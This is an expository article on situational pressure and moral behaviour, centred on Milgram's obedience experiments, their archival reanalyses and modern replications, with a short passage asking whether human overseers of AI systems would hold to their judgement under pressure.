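# Situational pressure and the stability of moral behaviour in humans

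## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Situational pressure is any feature of the circumstances, rather than the person, that pushes someone away from their moral commitments. Examples include an order from an authority, the example of a group, a position of power over others, and the person's own earlier good conduct. Social psychologists have studied such pressure since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in staged experiments, and they still disagree about how strong it is and why it works.

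In the early 1960s, an unemployed man of about fifty came to a laboratory at Yale University to help with what he thought was a study of memory. *The Perils of Obedience*, by Stanley Milgram, the psychologist who designed the study, calls him Fred Prozi. The experimenter asked Prozi to act as teacher, which meant reading word pairs to a man in another room, the learner, and punishing each wrong answer with a stronger electric shock than the last. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but Prozi did not know that. After the 180-volt switch he turned round and said, "I'm not going to kill that man in there." The experimenter told him that the experiment required him to continue. Prozi asked who would be responsible for any harm, the experimenter said that he would be, and Prozi went back to his list. He objected many more times, asked the experimenter to look in on the learner, and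 wondered aloud whether the man was dead, but he continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

Gretchen Brandt, a 31-year-old medical technician, heard much the same prompts from the experimenter and stopped at 210 volts. When he told her she had no other choice, she answered that they were there of their own free will. Both she and Prozi thought the learner was in danger, and both said they did not want to be responsible. Prozi, though, looked for someone else to take the responsibility and found the experimenter. Two people are too few to show that this explains why Brandt stopped and Prozi continued.

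The question is how far a moral commitment that a person shows in ordinary conditions predicts conduct in unfamiliar, high-stakes or power-laden ones. Most people never give strangers electric shocks, but few are ever told to by a scientist, so a clean record fits a weak commitment almost as well as a strong one. In *Obedience to Authority*, his 1974 book on the experiments, Milgram argued that many of the people who obeyed could state their values as well as anyone, and that those values had little to do with what they did under pressure. That view does not easily explain Brandt and the others who stopped, and a useful answer has to account for them as well as for Prozi.

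### Obedience, conformity and moral licensing

Obedience means doing what an authority tells one to do, and in this research it usually means harming someone on instruction. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) counts an act as obedience only if the demand conflicts with the person's own values and the person resolves the conflict by complying. On this stricter definition, a sadist who gives shocks on instruction is not obeying, because he has no objection to giving them, and neither is a participant who knows that the shocks are fake. The number of people who give shocks can therefore overstate the number who obey.

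*Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) defines a related term, compliance, as giving in to a request. In its account, obedience rests on an authority's place in a hierarchy, whereas people may also follow an authority because of their expertise. The two are hard to separate in a laboratory, because the scientist running an experiment is in charge of the room and is also the person most likely to know whether the equipment is dangerous. When he says the shocks are painful but harmless, a participant who continues may be deferring to his rank or trusting his expertise, and the second is a much more forgivable mistake.

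Conformity means shifting one's answer or conduct towards that of a group that has given no order. Noba's *Conformity and Obedience*, a teaching text, uses the word more loosely for the general tendency to act and think like the people nearby. Milgram reserved it for the influence of equals, who have no right to direct anyone. In his example, an army recruit obeys his officers' explicit orders but conforms when he picks up the slang and habits of the other recruits. Nobody has to tell him to talk like them, and he might well resist if they did.

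Milgram thought obedience and conformity differ most clearly in how people explain their behaviour afterwards. People who obeyed point to the order and deny any part in the decision, while people who conformed tend to deny that the group influenced them and blame wrong answers on poor eyesight or bad judgement. If he was right, people overstate the influence of orders and understate that of groups, so their accounts cannot replace a comparison with people who faced no such pressure.

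Moral licensing means behaving less morally because of an earlier moral act, and it can happen without a superior or a group. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who spends the day volunteering and then drops litter. This is licensing only if the volunteering led to the littering, since the volunteer may be a person who always drops litter. To test for this effect, researchers have one group do, plan or recall something good while a comparison group does something neutral, and then give both groups the same second task. Worse behaviour by the first group on that task counts as licensing, while better behaviour counts as moral consistency, in which one moral act makes the next more likely. Past conduct is a circumstance only in a loose sense, but it belongs with the other pressures because it can change from one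 day to the next while the person's values stay the same.

### Value, judgement, action and persistence

It would be natural to say of Prozi either "he can't really have thought it was wrong" or "he lost his nerve", but these describe different failures. The psychologist James Rest's model separates such failures. In this model, a person has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what is right, want to do it more than the alternatives, and carry it through. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) and *Bridging the Divide* (Stephens, 2018) both work from this model. For discussing evidence about pressure, a slightly different set of distinctions is more useful: holding a value, judging rightly in a particular case, acting on the judgement, and keeping to it over time.

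Holding a value means endorsing a general standard, such as that one should not hurt people who have done no harm. To judge rightly, a person must also see that the standard applies to the situation and work out what it requires. In an example from van den Berg and colleagues, a girl screams while her friends tease her, and a passer-by has to decide whether she is frightened or enjoying herself. They also imagine two drivers, each taking a mother to hospital in an emergency. One speeds and the other keeps to the limit for fear of injuring somebody, but both act out of care for others. Values can also conflict. Morris Braverman, a social worker who gave severe shocks in Milgram's laboratory, wrote a year later that he had served the value of a memory experiment at the expense of the value of not hurting a helpless person. He was appalled that he had been able to do it.

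People can judge correctly what is right and still fail to do it, which psychologists call the judgement-action gap. The standard example, which Stephens studies, is the student who believes that cheating is wrong but cheats anyway. Psychologists have catalogued the ways people live with this gap. One that the psychologist Albert Bandura listed, and that Prozi expressed aloud, is displacement of responsibility, the thought that someone else will answer for the act.

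Keeping to a decision is another separate matter, because pressure seldom ends at the first refusal. Prozi refused at 180 volts and again when he ran out of questions at 270, but both times he gave in within the next few instructions. A researcher who had ended the session at his first "I'm not going to" would have counted him among the people who held firm. Brandt refused and held to it despite everything the experimenter said.

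The distinction matters for reading the evidence because each method measures only some of the steps. A questionnaire about right and wrong measures values. A story with the question "what should this person do?" measures the judgement of a reader who is under no pressure. Studying action requires watching people act, and an hour in a laboratory gives only limited evidence about persistence. The steps also need not come in this order, as van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge. People revise their judgement to fit what they have already done, for instance by deciding that the victim deserved it. When someone who gave in to pressure says afterwards that it had not seemed wrong, they may have misjudged the situation at the time or revised their judgement later.

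### Percentages, effect sizes and publication bias

In Milgram's first experiment, twenty-five of the forty participants (62.5 per cent) went on to the last switch. This does not show that 62.5 per cent of all people would do the same. With only forty participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to about 76 per cent. The figure also belongs to one condition, meaning one version of an experiment with its own room, script and victim. *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching chapter on the experiments by Uzelac and Yang, reports that the share ranged from 0 to 92.5 per cent when Milgram changed those details. The chapter puts the average over all the versions at about 43 per cent, but that is not a general rate either, because it depends on which versions Milgram chose to run.

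A percentage also needs a baseline. Götz and colleagues argue that researchers should compare people who receive a demand with people whom the experimenter merely asks, and only the difference between the groups shows what the demand added. Even then, the percentage doesn't settle the central question of whether individuals behave consistently. A result of 25 out of 40 could mean that five in every eight people reliably obey and the rest reliably defy, or that everybody has a five-in-eight chance of giving way on any given day. Researchers who observe each person once cannot tell these cases apart, and looking for the right people would be worthwhile only in the first.

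Many studies measure something that comes in degrees, such as how much money people give away, and report an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary around the average. The common symbol is *d*; a variant, *g*, corrects for *d*'s tendency to be too large in small samples. Suppose a comparison group gives £10 to charity on average, people who have just recalled a good deed give £9, and the standard deviation is £5. The effect size is 0.2. If the second group gave £7, it would be 0.6.

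Conversions in Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, make these numbers easier to picture:

| Effect size | Share of the lower group whom the average member of the higher group exceeds | Chance that a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 66% |

An effect of 0.2 is about the difference in height between fifteen- and sixteen-year-old American girls, which is too small to notice in a crowd. An effect of 0.6 is visible, but if we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group will score higher about a third of the time. These conversions assume bell-shaped data, which donations often aren't, because many people give nothing. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but conceded that the values were somewhat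 arbitrary. Lovakov and Agadullina derived lower thresholds for social psychology, which *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives as 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65. An effect of 0.6 is close to large by that standard.

Published effects tend to be larger than the true ones because of publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. If twenty laboratories test a pressure that has no effect, on average one of them will find a difference that is statistically significant at the conventional 5 per cent level. If only that laboratory publishes, readers will see a single study reporting an effect that does not exist.

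Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, tried to estimate how much bias inflates published results. They compared 900 results drawn at random from psychology articles without pre-registration with 93 results from pre-registered studies, whose researchers had publicly recorded their methods and planned analysis before collecting data. The median correlation was 0.36 without pre-registration and 0.16 with it, which corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.8 against 0.3. Some of the gap may not be due to bias, because experiments made up nearly half of the pre-registered studies but only a fifth of the others. Selective analysis also inflates results, as selective publication does. Schäfer and Schwarz judge that no existing statistical correction reliably recovers the true effect size, so an average drawn from older published studies is probably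 an overestimate.

### Overseers of AI systems

An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor an AI system and who can correct, override or stop it. Anyone who plans to rely on overseers is predicting how they will behave, and Prozi and Brandt put predictions of this kind in doubt. Employers choose overseers in calm conditions, based on interviews, training and a record of careful work. But an overseer may have to act when a manager wants the system kept running, when every colleague has already approved its output, or when stopping it would cost a great deal of money. People who work on AI safety dispute how far such arrangements can rely on human judgement. Part of the dispute is about whether the conscience an overseer showed at the interview will still guide her when she has to decide whether to stop the system.

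## Milgram's obedience experiments and their repetitions

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, with 780 participants in all. Between versions, he changed where the learner sat, who gave the orders or who else was in the room. His results can therefore help show what raises or lowers obedience, as well as how common it is.

### One session, step by step

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, described the first version of the experiment. The participants were forty men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, among them postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. They had answered a newspaper advertisement or a letter seeking volunteers for a study of memory and learning. Milgram paid each of them $4.50 and told them the money was theirs for coming, whatever happened afterwards.

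Each man met what seemed to be another volunteer, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. The experimenter, a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, had the two draw slips from a hat to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips were marked "Teacher". The experimenter then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist, with paste "to avoid blisters and burns". When the accountant asked about the shocks, the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

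The shock generator had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". To make the machine convincing, the experimenter gave the participant a real shock of 45 volts. The participant then read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. The learner followed a script and gave about three wrong answers for every right one. After each mistake, the participant had to announce the voltage and press the switch, moving one switch higher every time.

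In this first version, the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts, then stopped answering and made no more noise. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on. In almost all the later versions, the participant could hear the learner's voice. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes how the learner grunted at 75 volts, complained loudly at 120, demanded to be let out at 150, gave an agonised scream at 285 and soon afterwards fell silent.

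If the participant balked, the experimenter used four set replies, or prods, in order. He began with "Please continue", then told the participant that the experiment required him to go on, then that going on was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. For a participant who gave in and then objected again at the next switch, the experimenter went back to "Please continue", so someone could object a dozen times and still count as fully obedient.

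In the first version, 26 of the 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, five men stopped there, and nine stopped between 315 and 375. Few of the men were calm. Milgram saw participants sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen laughed nervously, and one of them, an encyclopedia salesman, had such a violent fit of laughter that the experimenter had to halt the session.

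### Obedience in different versions

In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the count for every version against Milgram's handwritten summary sheets in the Yale archives. The table lists thirteen of their counts, followed by the total for the 21 versions in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts. Except where the description differs, the learner was a stranger in another room whom the participant could hear.

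| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reads the words while another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Learner does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Women as participants | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Voice feedback (the usual baseline) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
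| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
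| All 21 versions | 323 of 740 | 43.6% |

When participants chose the shock levels themselves, 39 of 40 stopped short of the maximum. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Milgram's participants were looking for an excuse to hurt someone. In the condition in the top row, participants read out the words while somebody else pressed the switch. That was enough distance for all but three of them to continue to the end, although the learner screamed just as before.

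In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as the learner came closer and when the experimenter went away. Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland later found the same two effects, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024).

In the two versions missing from the total, continuing the shocks would have meant defying the experimenter. In one, the learner asked for more shocks and the experimenter said to stop. In the other, the experimenter and the learner swapped roles. All forty participants stopped. A Scientific American article adds a third version in which nobody reached 450 volts, where two experimenters disagreed. The table has 4 of 20 for that version because Haslam and colleagues counted only its second part. The first part ended at 150 volts, which gave some participants no chance to defy the experimenter.

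Most students learn about only some versions of Milgram's experiment. Haslam and colleagues checked ten social psychology textbooks and found that none of them mentioned nine of the versions, including the one with the highest obedience and the one that paired friends and relatives.

### Separating the influences

Comparing two versions of Milgram's experiment can mislead, because versions often differ in more than one way. In one version often cited in textbooks, the experimenter left and an actor posing as a fellow volunteer suggested the shock levels. Only 4 of 20 participants continued to the highest shock. This version replaced the experimenter with someone who lacked authority, but it also replaced orders with suggestions. The lack of orders might explain the result just as well as the lack of authority, though the usual conclusion is that people do not obey someone who lacks authority.

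Haslam and colleagues tried to separate such influences with logistic regression, a statistical method for outcomes that either happen or don't. They described each version by fourteen features, such as whether the experimenter was present and whether he gave orders. They estimated how much each feature changed the odds of reaching 450 volts if the others stayed the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rate of 62.5 per cent means odds of 62.5 to 37.5, or about 1.67.

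Each feature receives a coefficient, *B*, and raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power *B* gives the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. For fellow teachers who refuse to go on, *B* was −2.49, which gives a factor of about 0.083. Starting from the 62.5 per cent of the baseline version, the calculation runs:

1.67 × 0.083 ≈ 0.138, and 0.138 ÷ (1 + 0.138) ≈ 0.12

The second step converts the odds back into an obedience rate, which falls from 62.5 per cent to about 12 per cent with two defiant peers. This differs slightly from the 10 per cent Milgram observed because the regression estimates its baseline from all the versions together. With a standard error of 0.60 on the coefficient, the rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 31 per cent, but even 31 per cent is only half the original rate.

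Eight of the fourteen features had a statistically significant effect. The experimenter's orders had the largest effect. When he did not specify the shock level, the odds of a participant reaching 450 volts fell by about 94 per cent. Having someone else press the switch multiplied the odds by about nine, and the experimenter's absence cut them by about two thirds. Features of the experimenter and features of the relationship between participant and learner predicted the result about equally well, so an explanation that leaves out the influence of either the authority or the victim will miss about half of the effect of Milgram's changes.

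Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of some well-known influences, including the setting. Milgram moved one version to a dingy office in industrial Bridgeport, and writers often cite the lower obedience rate there as proof that Yale's prestige kept people obedient. The raw counts show why the effect is not reliable. The Bridgeport learner mentioned heart trouble at the start, as he also did in two versions at Yale. Those two differed from each other only in the actors, yet 26 of 40 participants obeyed in one and 20 of 40 in the other, a gap of fifteen percentage points. In Bridgeport, 19 obeyed, one fewer than in the lower of the two Yale versions.

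Peers reduced obedience more than they increased it. Obedience nearly disappeared when two colleagues refused to go on, but rose only from 62.5 to 72.5 per cent when two urged the participant to continue, an effect that was not clearly distinguishable from chance in the regression. An authority without credentials appeared more effective than the scientist, but Haslam and colleagues rightly suspect that this result is unreliable, since it rests on two versions with twenty participants each. It still weakens the textbook reading of the fellow volunteer, because in one of those versions he had the authority to set the shocks and 11 of 20 people obeyed him to the end.

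The regression cannot correct for the way Milgram chose his versions. He designed them one at a time as questions occurred to him, with samples of forty or twenty. Many features appear in only one version, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of having a friend as the learner from everything else that was different about one group of twenty people. It also leaves out whether participants believed the shocks were real and how closely the experimenter kept to his script. The large effects, such as those of orders and defiant peers, can still be credible despite many of these problems, but a difference of ten or fifteen points between two versions is too small to rely on.

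The differences between versions also don't explain why people in the same version behaved so differently. All fourteen features together reached 0.30 on Nagelkerke's *R*², a common measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. The remaining variation could come from character, chance or both. In *Obedience Lite*, Elms (2009) recalls watching about a hundred sessions from behind a two-way mirror as Milgram's research assistant in the summer of 1961. He and Milgram competed to guess who would obey, but they never became fully accurate.

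Several months later Elms invited forty participants back for interviews and personality tests. Twenty had obeyed in versions that made refusal easy, and twenty had refused in versions that made it hard. These people were the most likely to have a stable tendency to obey or defy, if anyone in the experiments did. The two groups did not differ significantly on any standard scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used test, although Elms found some differences that seemed related to obedience. With twenty people in each group, a difference had to reach about 0.65 standard deviations to be significant, so Elms could easily have missed a moderate one.

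### Why later researchers stop at 150 volts

Nobody could get permission to run Milgram's full procedure today. In *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram"*, Miller (2009) thinks the main obstacle is the experimenter's prods to continue, more than the stress or the deception. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires researchers to respect a participant's wish to withdraw, but Milgram's experimenter told participants who wanted to stop, "You have no other choice."

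Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, made the best argument for a shorter version of the experiment. He combined eight of Milgram's experiments and looked at where people stopped. Refusals did not become more frequent as the learner's cries grew worse, which is evidence that growing sympathy for him was not what made people stop. Nearly 37 per cent of those who refused did so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. The next most common point, 315 volts, accounted for less than 11 per cent. Versions with more refusals at 150 volts also had less obedience overall, which was true of no other voltage.

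Packer concluded that people who refused to continue thought the learner's right to leave overrode the experimenter's orders. The first version of the experiment supports him on when people refused, because the learner did not demand to leave at 150 volts and nobody stopped before 300. The evidence that they refused because of the learner's rights is weaker. In one version the learner said at the outset that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted, and 16 of 40 participants still went to the end. That is fewer than in the baseline version, but the effect was not statistically significant in the regression by Haslam and colleagues.

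The learner's demand at 150 volts to be released seems to have changed when people refused more than whether they did. In the version without the demand, 26 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the version with the demand and the screams that followed. If a researcher had stopped the version without the demand at 150 volts, every participant would have counted as obedient. The 150-volt switch is informative only because of what the learner says there, so a shortened experiment must keep those words to rely on Packer's argument.

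### The American repetition

In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) reported testing seventy adults in 2006 with a procedure other researchers now call "obedience lite". He used Milgram's version in which the learner mentions a heart complaint, and ended each session at 150 volts, when the participant had heard the learner demand to be released. Burger counted participants as obedient if they were willing to go further. He noted that 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who passed this point had continued to the last switch.

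Seventy per cent of Burger's participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's version. Elms, who had told audiences for years that obedience had probably declined since the 1960s, conceded that the difference was not close to statistically significant. In Milgram's version, 33 of the 40 men went on past this point, and 79 per cent of those 33 continued to the end. If the same share of Burger's obedient participants had done so, full obedience would have been about 55 per cent. Because the 79 per cent figure comes from 33 men in the early 1960s, it is a reasonable basis only for a guess about 2006.

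Burger's safeguards may also have changed the result. He excluded anyone who had heard of Milgram's work and anyone who seemed likely to find the session too upsetting. These and his other checks removed well over half of the volunteers, and Elms argues that the people removed were the most likely to refuse. Burger also reduced the sample shock from 45 volts to 15, which Elms describes as a slight tickle, so participants may have concluded that the machine was not very dangerous. All three changes would raise obedience. However, Burger also told people repeatedly that they could leave and keep their $50, which should have lowered it. Miller wonders what they made of this when the experimenter later told them that they had no choice. Nobody knows how far these effects offset each other, so the similarity between Burger's 70 per cent and Milgram's 82.5 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems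 that the public is as obedient as before.

In a second condition, participants first watched another teacher refuse to continue. Burger expected obedience to fall, as it had steeply in the 1960s, but it did not fall significantly. The result is only partly comparable with Milgram's 4 of 40, because Milgram used two defiant peers, and the first walked out at 150 volts, when the participant was already deeply involved. Burger used one, who refused less dramatically and before the participant had pressed any switches. Miller suggests that an example of defiance influences people who are already looking for a way out, and that at such low voltages Burger's participants may not yet have been looking for one. Still, the result shows that a single dissenter does not reliably reduce obedience.

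### The Polish repetitions

Most of the recent experiments come from SWPS University. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues ran the first, reported in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), with forty men and forty women, aged 18 to 69 according to Medical Xpress (2017). Smith (2017) reported in *New Milgram replication in Poland* that ninety per cent pressed the tenth switch. Smith says this switch was labelled 450 volts, but the tenth switch is marked 150. The researchers also wanted to know whether people were more reluctant to shock a woman, but too few participants refused to give a clear answer.

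In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) tested whether people obey because they respect science. They recruited participants online and replaced the bulky generator with a small device attached to a computer. Sessions took place either at a university or elsewhere, and participants were told they were helping with either scientific research or a marketing test. Neither the place nor the purpose made a significant difference, and obedience was about as high as in the 1960s. This agrees with the weak effect of Milgram's move to Bridgeport, and it counts against theories that people obey because they believe in the scientific cause.

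Grzyb, Dolinski and Cantarero, in *Authority Knows No Gender*, found that 90 per cent of participants obeyed a male professor and 88 per cent obeyed a female one. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, adds that the two professors needed about the same number of prods.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that Milgram's "teachers" were examiners, who tested a stranger and punished his mistakes without teaching him anything. The researchers therefore had forty participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables until he could answer without errors. Another forty met him only briefly and left him to study alone. Both groups then sat down at the shock generator.

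Ninety per cent of the examiners pressed all ten switches, against 77.5 per cent of the real teachers, so four examiners and nine teachers refused. The odds of refusing were 2.61 times as high among the teachers, which Grzyb and Dolinski take to suggest a real difference. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 9.32, so the data are consistent with anything from slightly lower odds of refusing among the teachers to odds nine times as high. Their better evidence is that the experimenter had to prod the teachers more often, a statistically significant difference. Teaching someone may well make people more reluctant to hurt him, but Grzyb and Dolinski acknowledge that eight minutes of doing anything together might have had the same effect.

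All the Polish comparisons rest on very few refusals, because about nine people in ten obeyed. If four people refuse in one group of forty, eleven must refuse in the other for the difference to be significant on a standard test. Even if a change in the circumstances more than doubled the number of refusals, an experiment of this size would probably not detect the effect. The findings on gender, and perhaps those on the setting and the marketing story, therefore rule out only large effects.

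### What a session that ends at 150 volts cannot show

The 90 per cent in Poland and Burger's 70 per cent may not measure the same thing. Grzyb and Dolinski left the learner's demand for release out of their teaching study, to spare participants distress, and counted everyone who pressed the tenth switch. Their participants heard cries of pain but no request to stop, whereas Burger's heard the request and had to decide whether to ignore it. Since that request was what set 150 volts apart in Milgram's data, the 79 per cent figure is no basis for estimating how many of the examiners would have gone on to 450.

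Even with the demand in place, a short session misses most of the people who would eventually refuse. Elms points out that 63 per cent of the refusals in Packer's data came at voltages other than 150, many of them later. Miller counted 540 participants in the 16 versions in which an experimenter gave explicit orders to shock a protesting victim, and 60 per cent of them defied him before the end. The shortened procedure makes people look much more submissive than the long one does, partly because it ends before many of them have decided what to do.

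Stopping at lower voltages also removes most of the conflict. Participants trembled, cried and had laughing fits mainly at the higher voltages, and these reactions were Milgram's best evidence that people were acting against their own values. Miller suspects that obedience at low voltages may be different, a fairly untroubled willingness to go along with a professor's instructions. Götz and colleagues define obedience more strictly, as complying against one's own values, and some of this behaviour might not meet that definition.

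Gretchen Brandt stopped at 210 volts and Fred Prozi went on to 450, but both would have counted as obedient if their sessions had ended at 150 volts.

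## What the recordings show, and the rival explanations of obedience

Milgram's counts record little about each session beyond the last switch the participant pressed, but he also taped the sessions and the interviews that followed. His papers at Yale became open to researchers around the mid-1990s, and several researchers have since used the tapes to study how participants behaved before the last switch and how they explained their behaviour minutes later.

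### What participants did besides pressing the switch

For each shock, the participant had to follow five steps: read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins describes how the experimenter drilled participants in this sequence. They practised it until they had given seven shocks. He told them that following it exactly was very important, and printed instructions stayed on the desk throughout.

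David Kaposi and David Sumeghy coded 136 recordings from four versies close to the baseline, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. They counted a violation whenever a participant skipped a step or did it in a way that defeated its purpose. On average, fully obedient participants broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent of completed sequences for those who eventually refused. No obedient participant followed the procedure throughout, but that would have taken thirty flawless sequences in a row, so the 48.4 per cent figure is more informative.

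Some of the gap between the groups may only reflect how long they stayed. Violations were rare while the learner was quiet, rose sharply when he protested and remained common after he fell silent, and people who refused missed much of the later part. Robbins reports that obedient participants read the next question over the learner's protests in 28.7 per cent of the sequences that contained a protest, against 9.4 per cent for the others. Comparing the groups at the same point in the session avoids the problem of how long they stayed, and the obedient group did this more often at every protest.

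A learner who was screaming could not hear the question, so he was bound to fail it and receive another shock. Participants who talked over him were still punishing him but had stopped testing his memory. The experimenter rarely corrected them. He had set replies for people who would not press the switch, but none for people who forgot to announce the voltage. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence worked as a form of coercion, because the stated rules lapsed while the pressure to give shocks remained. A simpler reading is that participants learned which of his instructions he cared about. The tapes don't show which reading is correct, and Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that stress, forgetfulness or a deliberate way of coping could each have caused the violations.

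### The experimenter's departures from his script

The experimenter did not keep to the procedure either. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, reports what two other researchers found in the archive. Stephen Gibson found that the experimenter repeated his four prods, used them out of order, left some out and added five that Milgram never published. In one session he left the room, supposedly to ask whether the learner was willing to go on. Gina Perry found that he ended sessions promptly after the fourth prod in the early versions but became less strict about this as the months passed. In the version with female participants, he told one woman 26 times to continue. Milgram's finding that men and women were equally obedient is unreliable because the women may have faced more pressure.

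It is less clear that the extra pressure worked. Kaposi also studied everything the experimenter said in 140 sessions, and describes the results in The Open University's *'Please continue'*. The experimenter said "Please continue" almost three times as often as all the other prods together, and participants nearly always continued. When the experimenter argued with participants, they tended to leave. He may have argued mainly with people who were about to leave anyway, so this does not show that arguing backfired, but it counts against the idea that he persuaded reluctant people to continue. In one session, a participant who had just given 405 volts and heard only silence asked, "Think he's alright?" The experimenter said "Please continue", and the participant announced 420 volts.

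### Whether participants believed in the shocks

In 1968, Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that Milgram had probably not fooled his participants. In their view, even those who did not see through the trick would have sensed that Yale would not let anyone come to serious harm, so they could press every switch without thinking they were doing wrong. Milgram replied that 80.1 per cent of his participants later said they had either fully believed the shocks were real or thought they probably were.

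The interviews seem to favour Orne and Holland. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, 46 with obedient participants and 45 with people who had refused. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, reports that 72 per cent of the obedient participants said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Participants could think this without believing that the shocks were fake. One man said, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me", which suggests that he trusted the experimenter to step in. The experimenter had also told everyone that the shocks would do no permanent damage, and some participants may have believed him. Those who had just gone up to 450 volts also had an obvious motive to say that the learner was fine.

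Perry, Brannigan and colleagues looked for a link between belief and behaviour in an unpublished analysis by Taketo Murata, Milgram's assistant (*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, 2020). In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. If belief were unrelated to behaviour, so that each version was equally likely to come out either way, 18 or more versions would show this pattern about once in 200 times. The link is therefore probably real, although a count of versions does not measure its strength. Perry told PsyPost that obedience was less automatic than Milgram claimed and depended on commonsense judgements about whether the situation was real (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, 2019).

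Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reanalysed Milgram's data and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, published in Scientific American, they report that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient people reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why anyone who knew the shocks were fake would have been so distressed.

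Both findings could be correct. Perry and colleagues compared full believers with everyone else, a group that would include people who thought the shocks were probably real. That comparison could show a modest difference even if overall levels of belief looked much alike. Neither analysis can show that doubt caused obedience, because participants reported their beliefs after the session. Those who had gone to 450 volts had a reason to remember doubting that the shocks were real, and those who had refused had a reason to remember believing it. These motives alone could produce the pattern that Perry and colleagues found.

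According to Niemi and her co-authors, Milgram told participants that the shocks were fake and then asked whether they had believed the shocks were real. For most participants, this cannot have happened on the day of the experiment. Russell reports that about the first 600 went home thinking they had given real shocks. They had been told only that the alarming labels on the machine were meant for small animals. One of them evidently believed the shocks were real, because he later checked the obituaries in a newspaper to see whether he had helped to kill the learner.

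By Milgram's own figure, a fifth of participants did not report believing that the shocks were real. If they were equally common in every version of the experiment, they would account for less than a third of the 62.5 per cent who obeyed in the baseline version, even if all of them obeyed. Disbelief probably raised Milgram's percentages, but it can explain most of the obedience only if many people who said they had believed were misremembering or lying.

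Russell and Gregory argue that the dispute matters less than both sides think. Because of the wall, participants could suspect a trick but could not be certain of one, and a person who is unsure whether he is hurting someone ought to stop. Some did. In the version with friends and relatives, one man said he did not believe in the shocks. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just finish, then, the man replied, "I can't take that chance." This argument rebuts the claim that doubters did nothing wrong, but it also changes what the experiment measured. Many of the people who went to 450 volts may have been willing only to risk harming a stranger, which is a lesser failing than being willing to harm him. How much less depends on how strong their doubts were at the time, which nobody measured.

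### The agentic state

If most participants thought they might be hurting someone, their obedience still needs explaining. Four explanations have attracted the most attention, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Why people continue | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | They see themselves as instruments of the experimenter | Obedient people hold him responsible, and themselves much less so |
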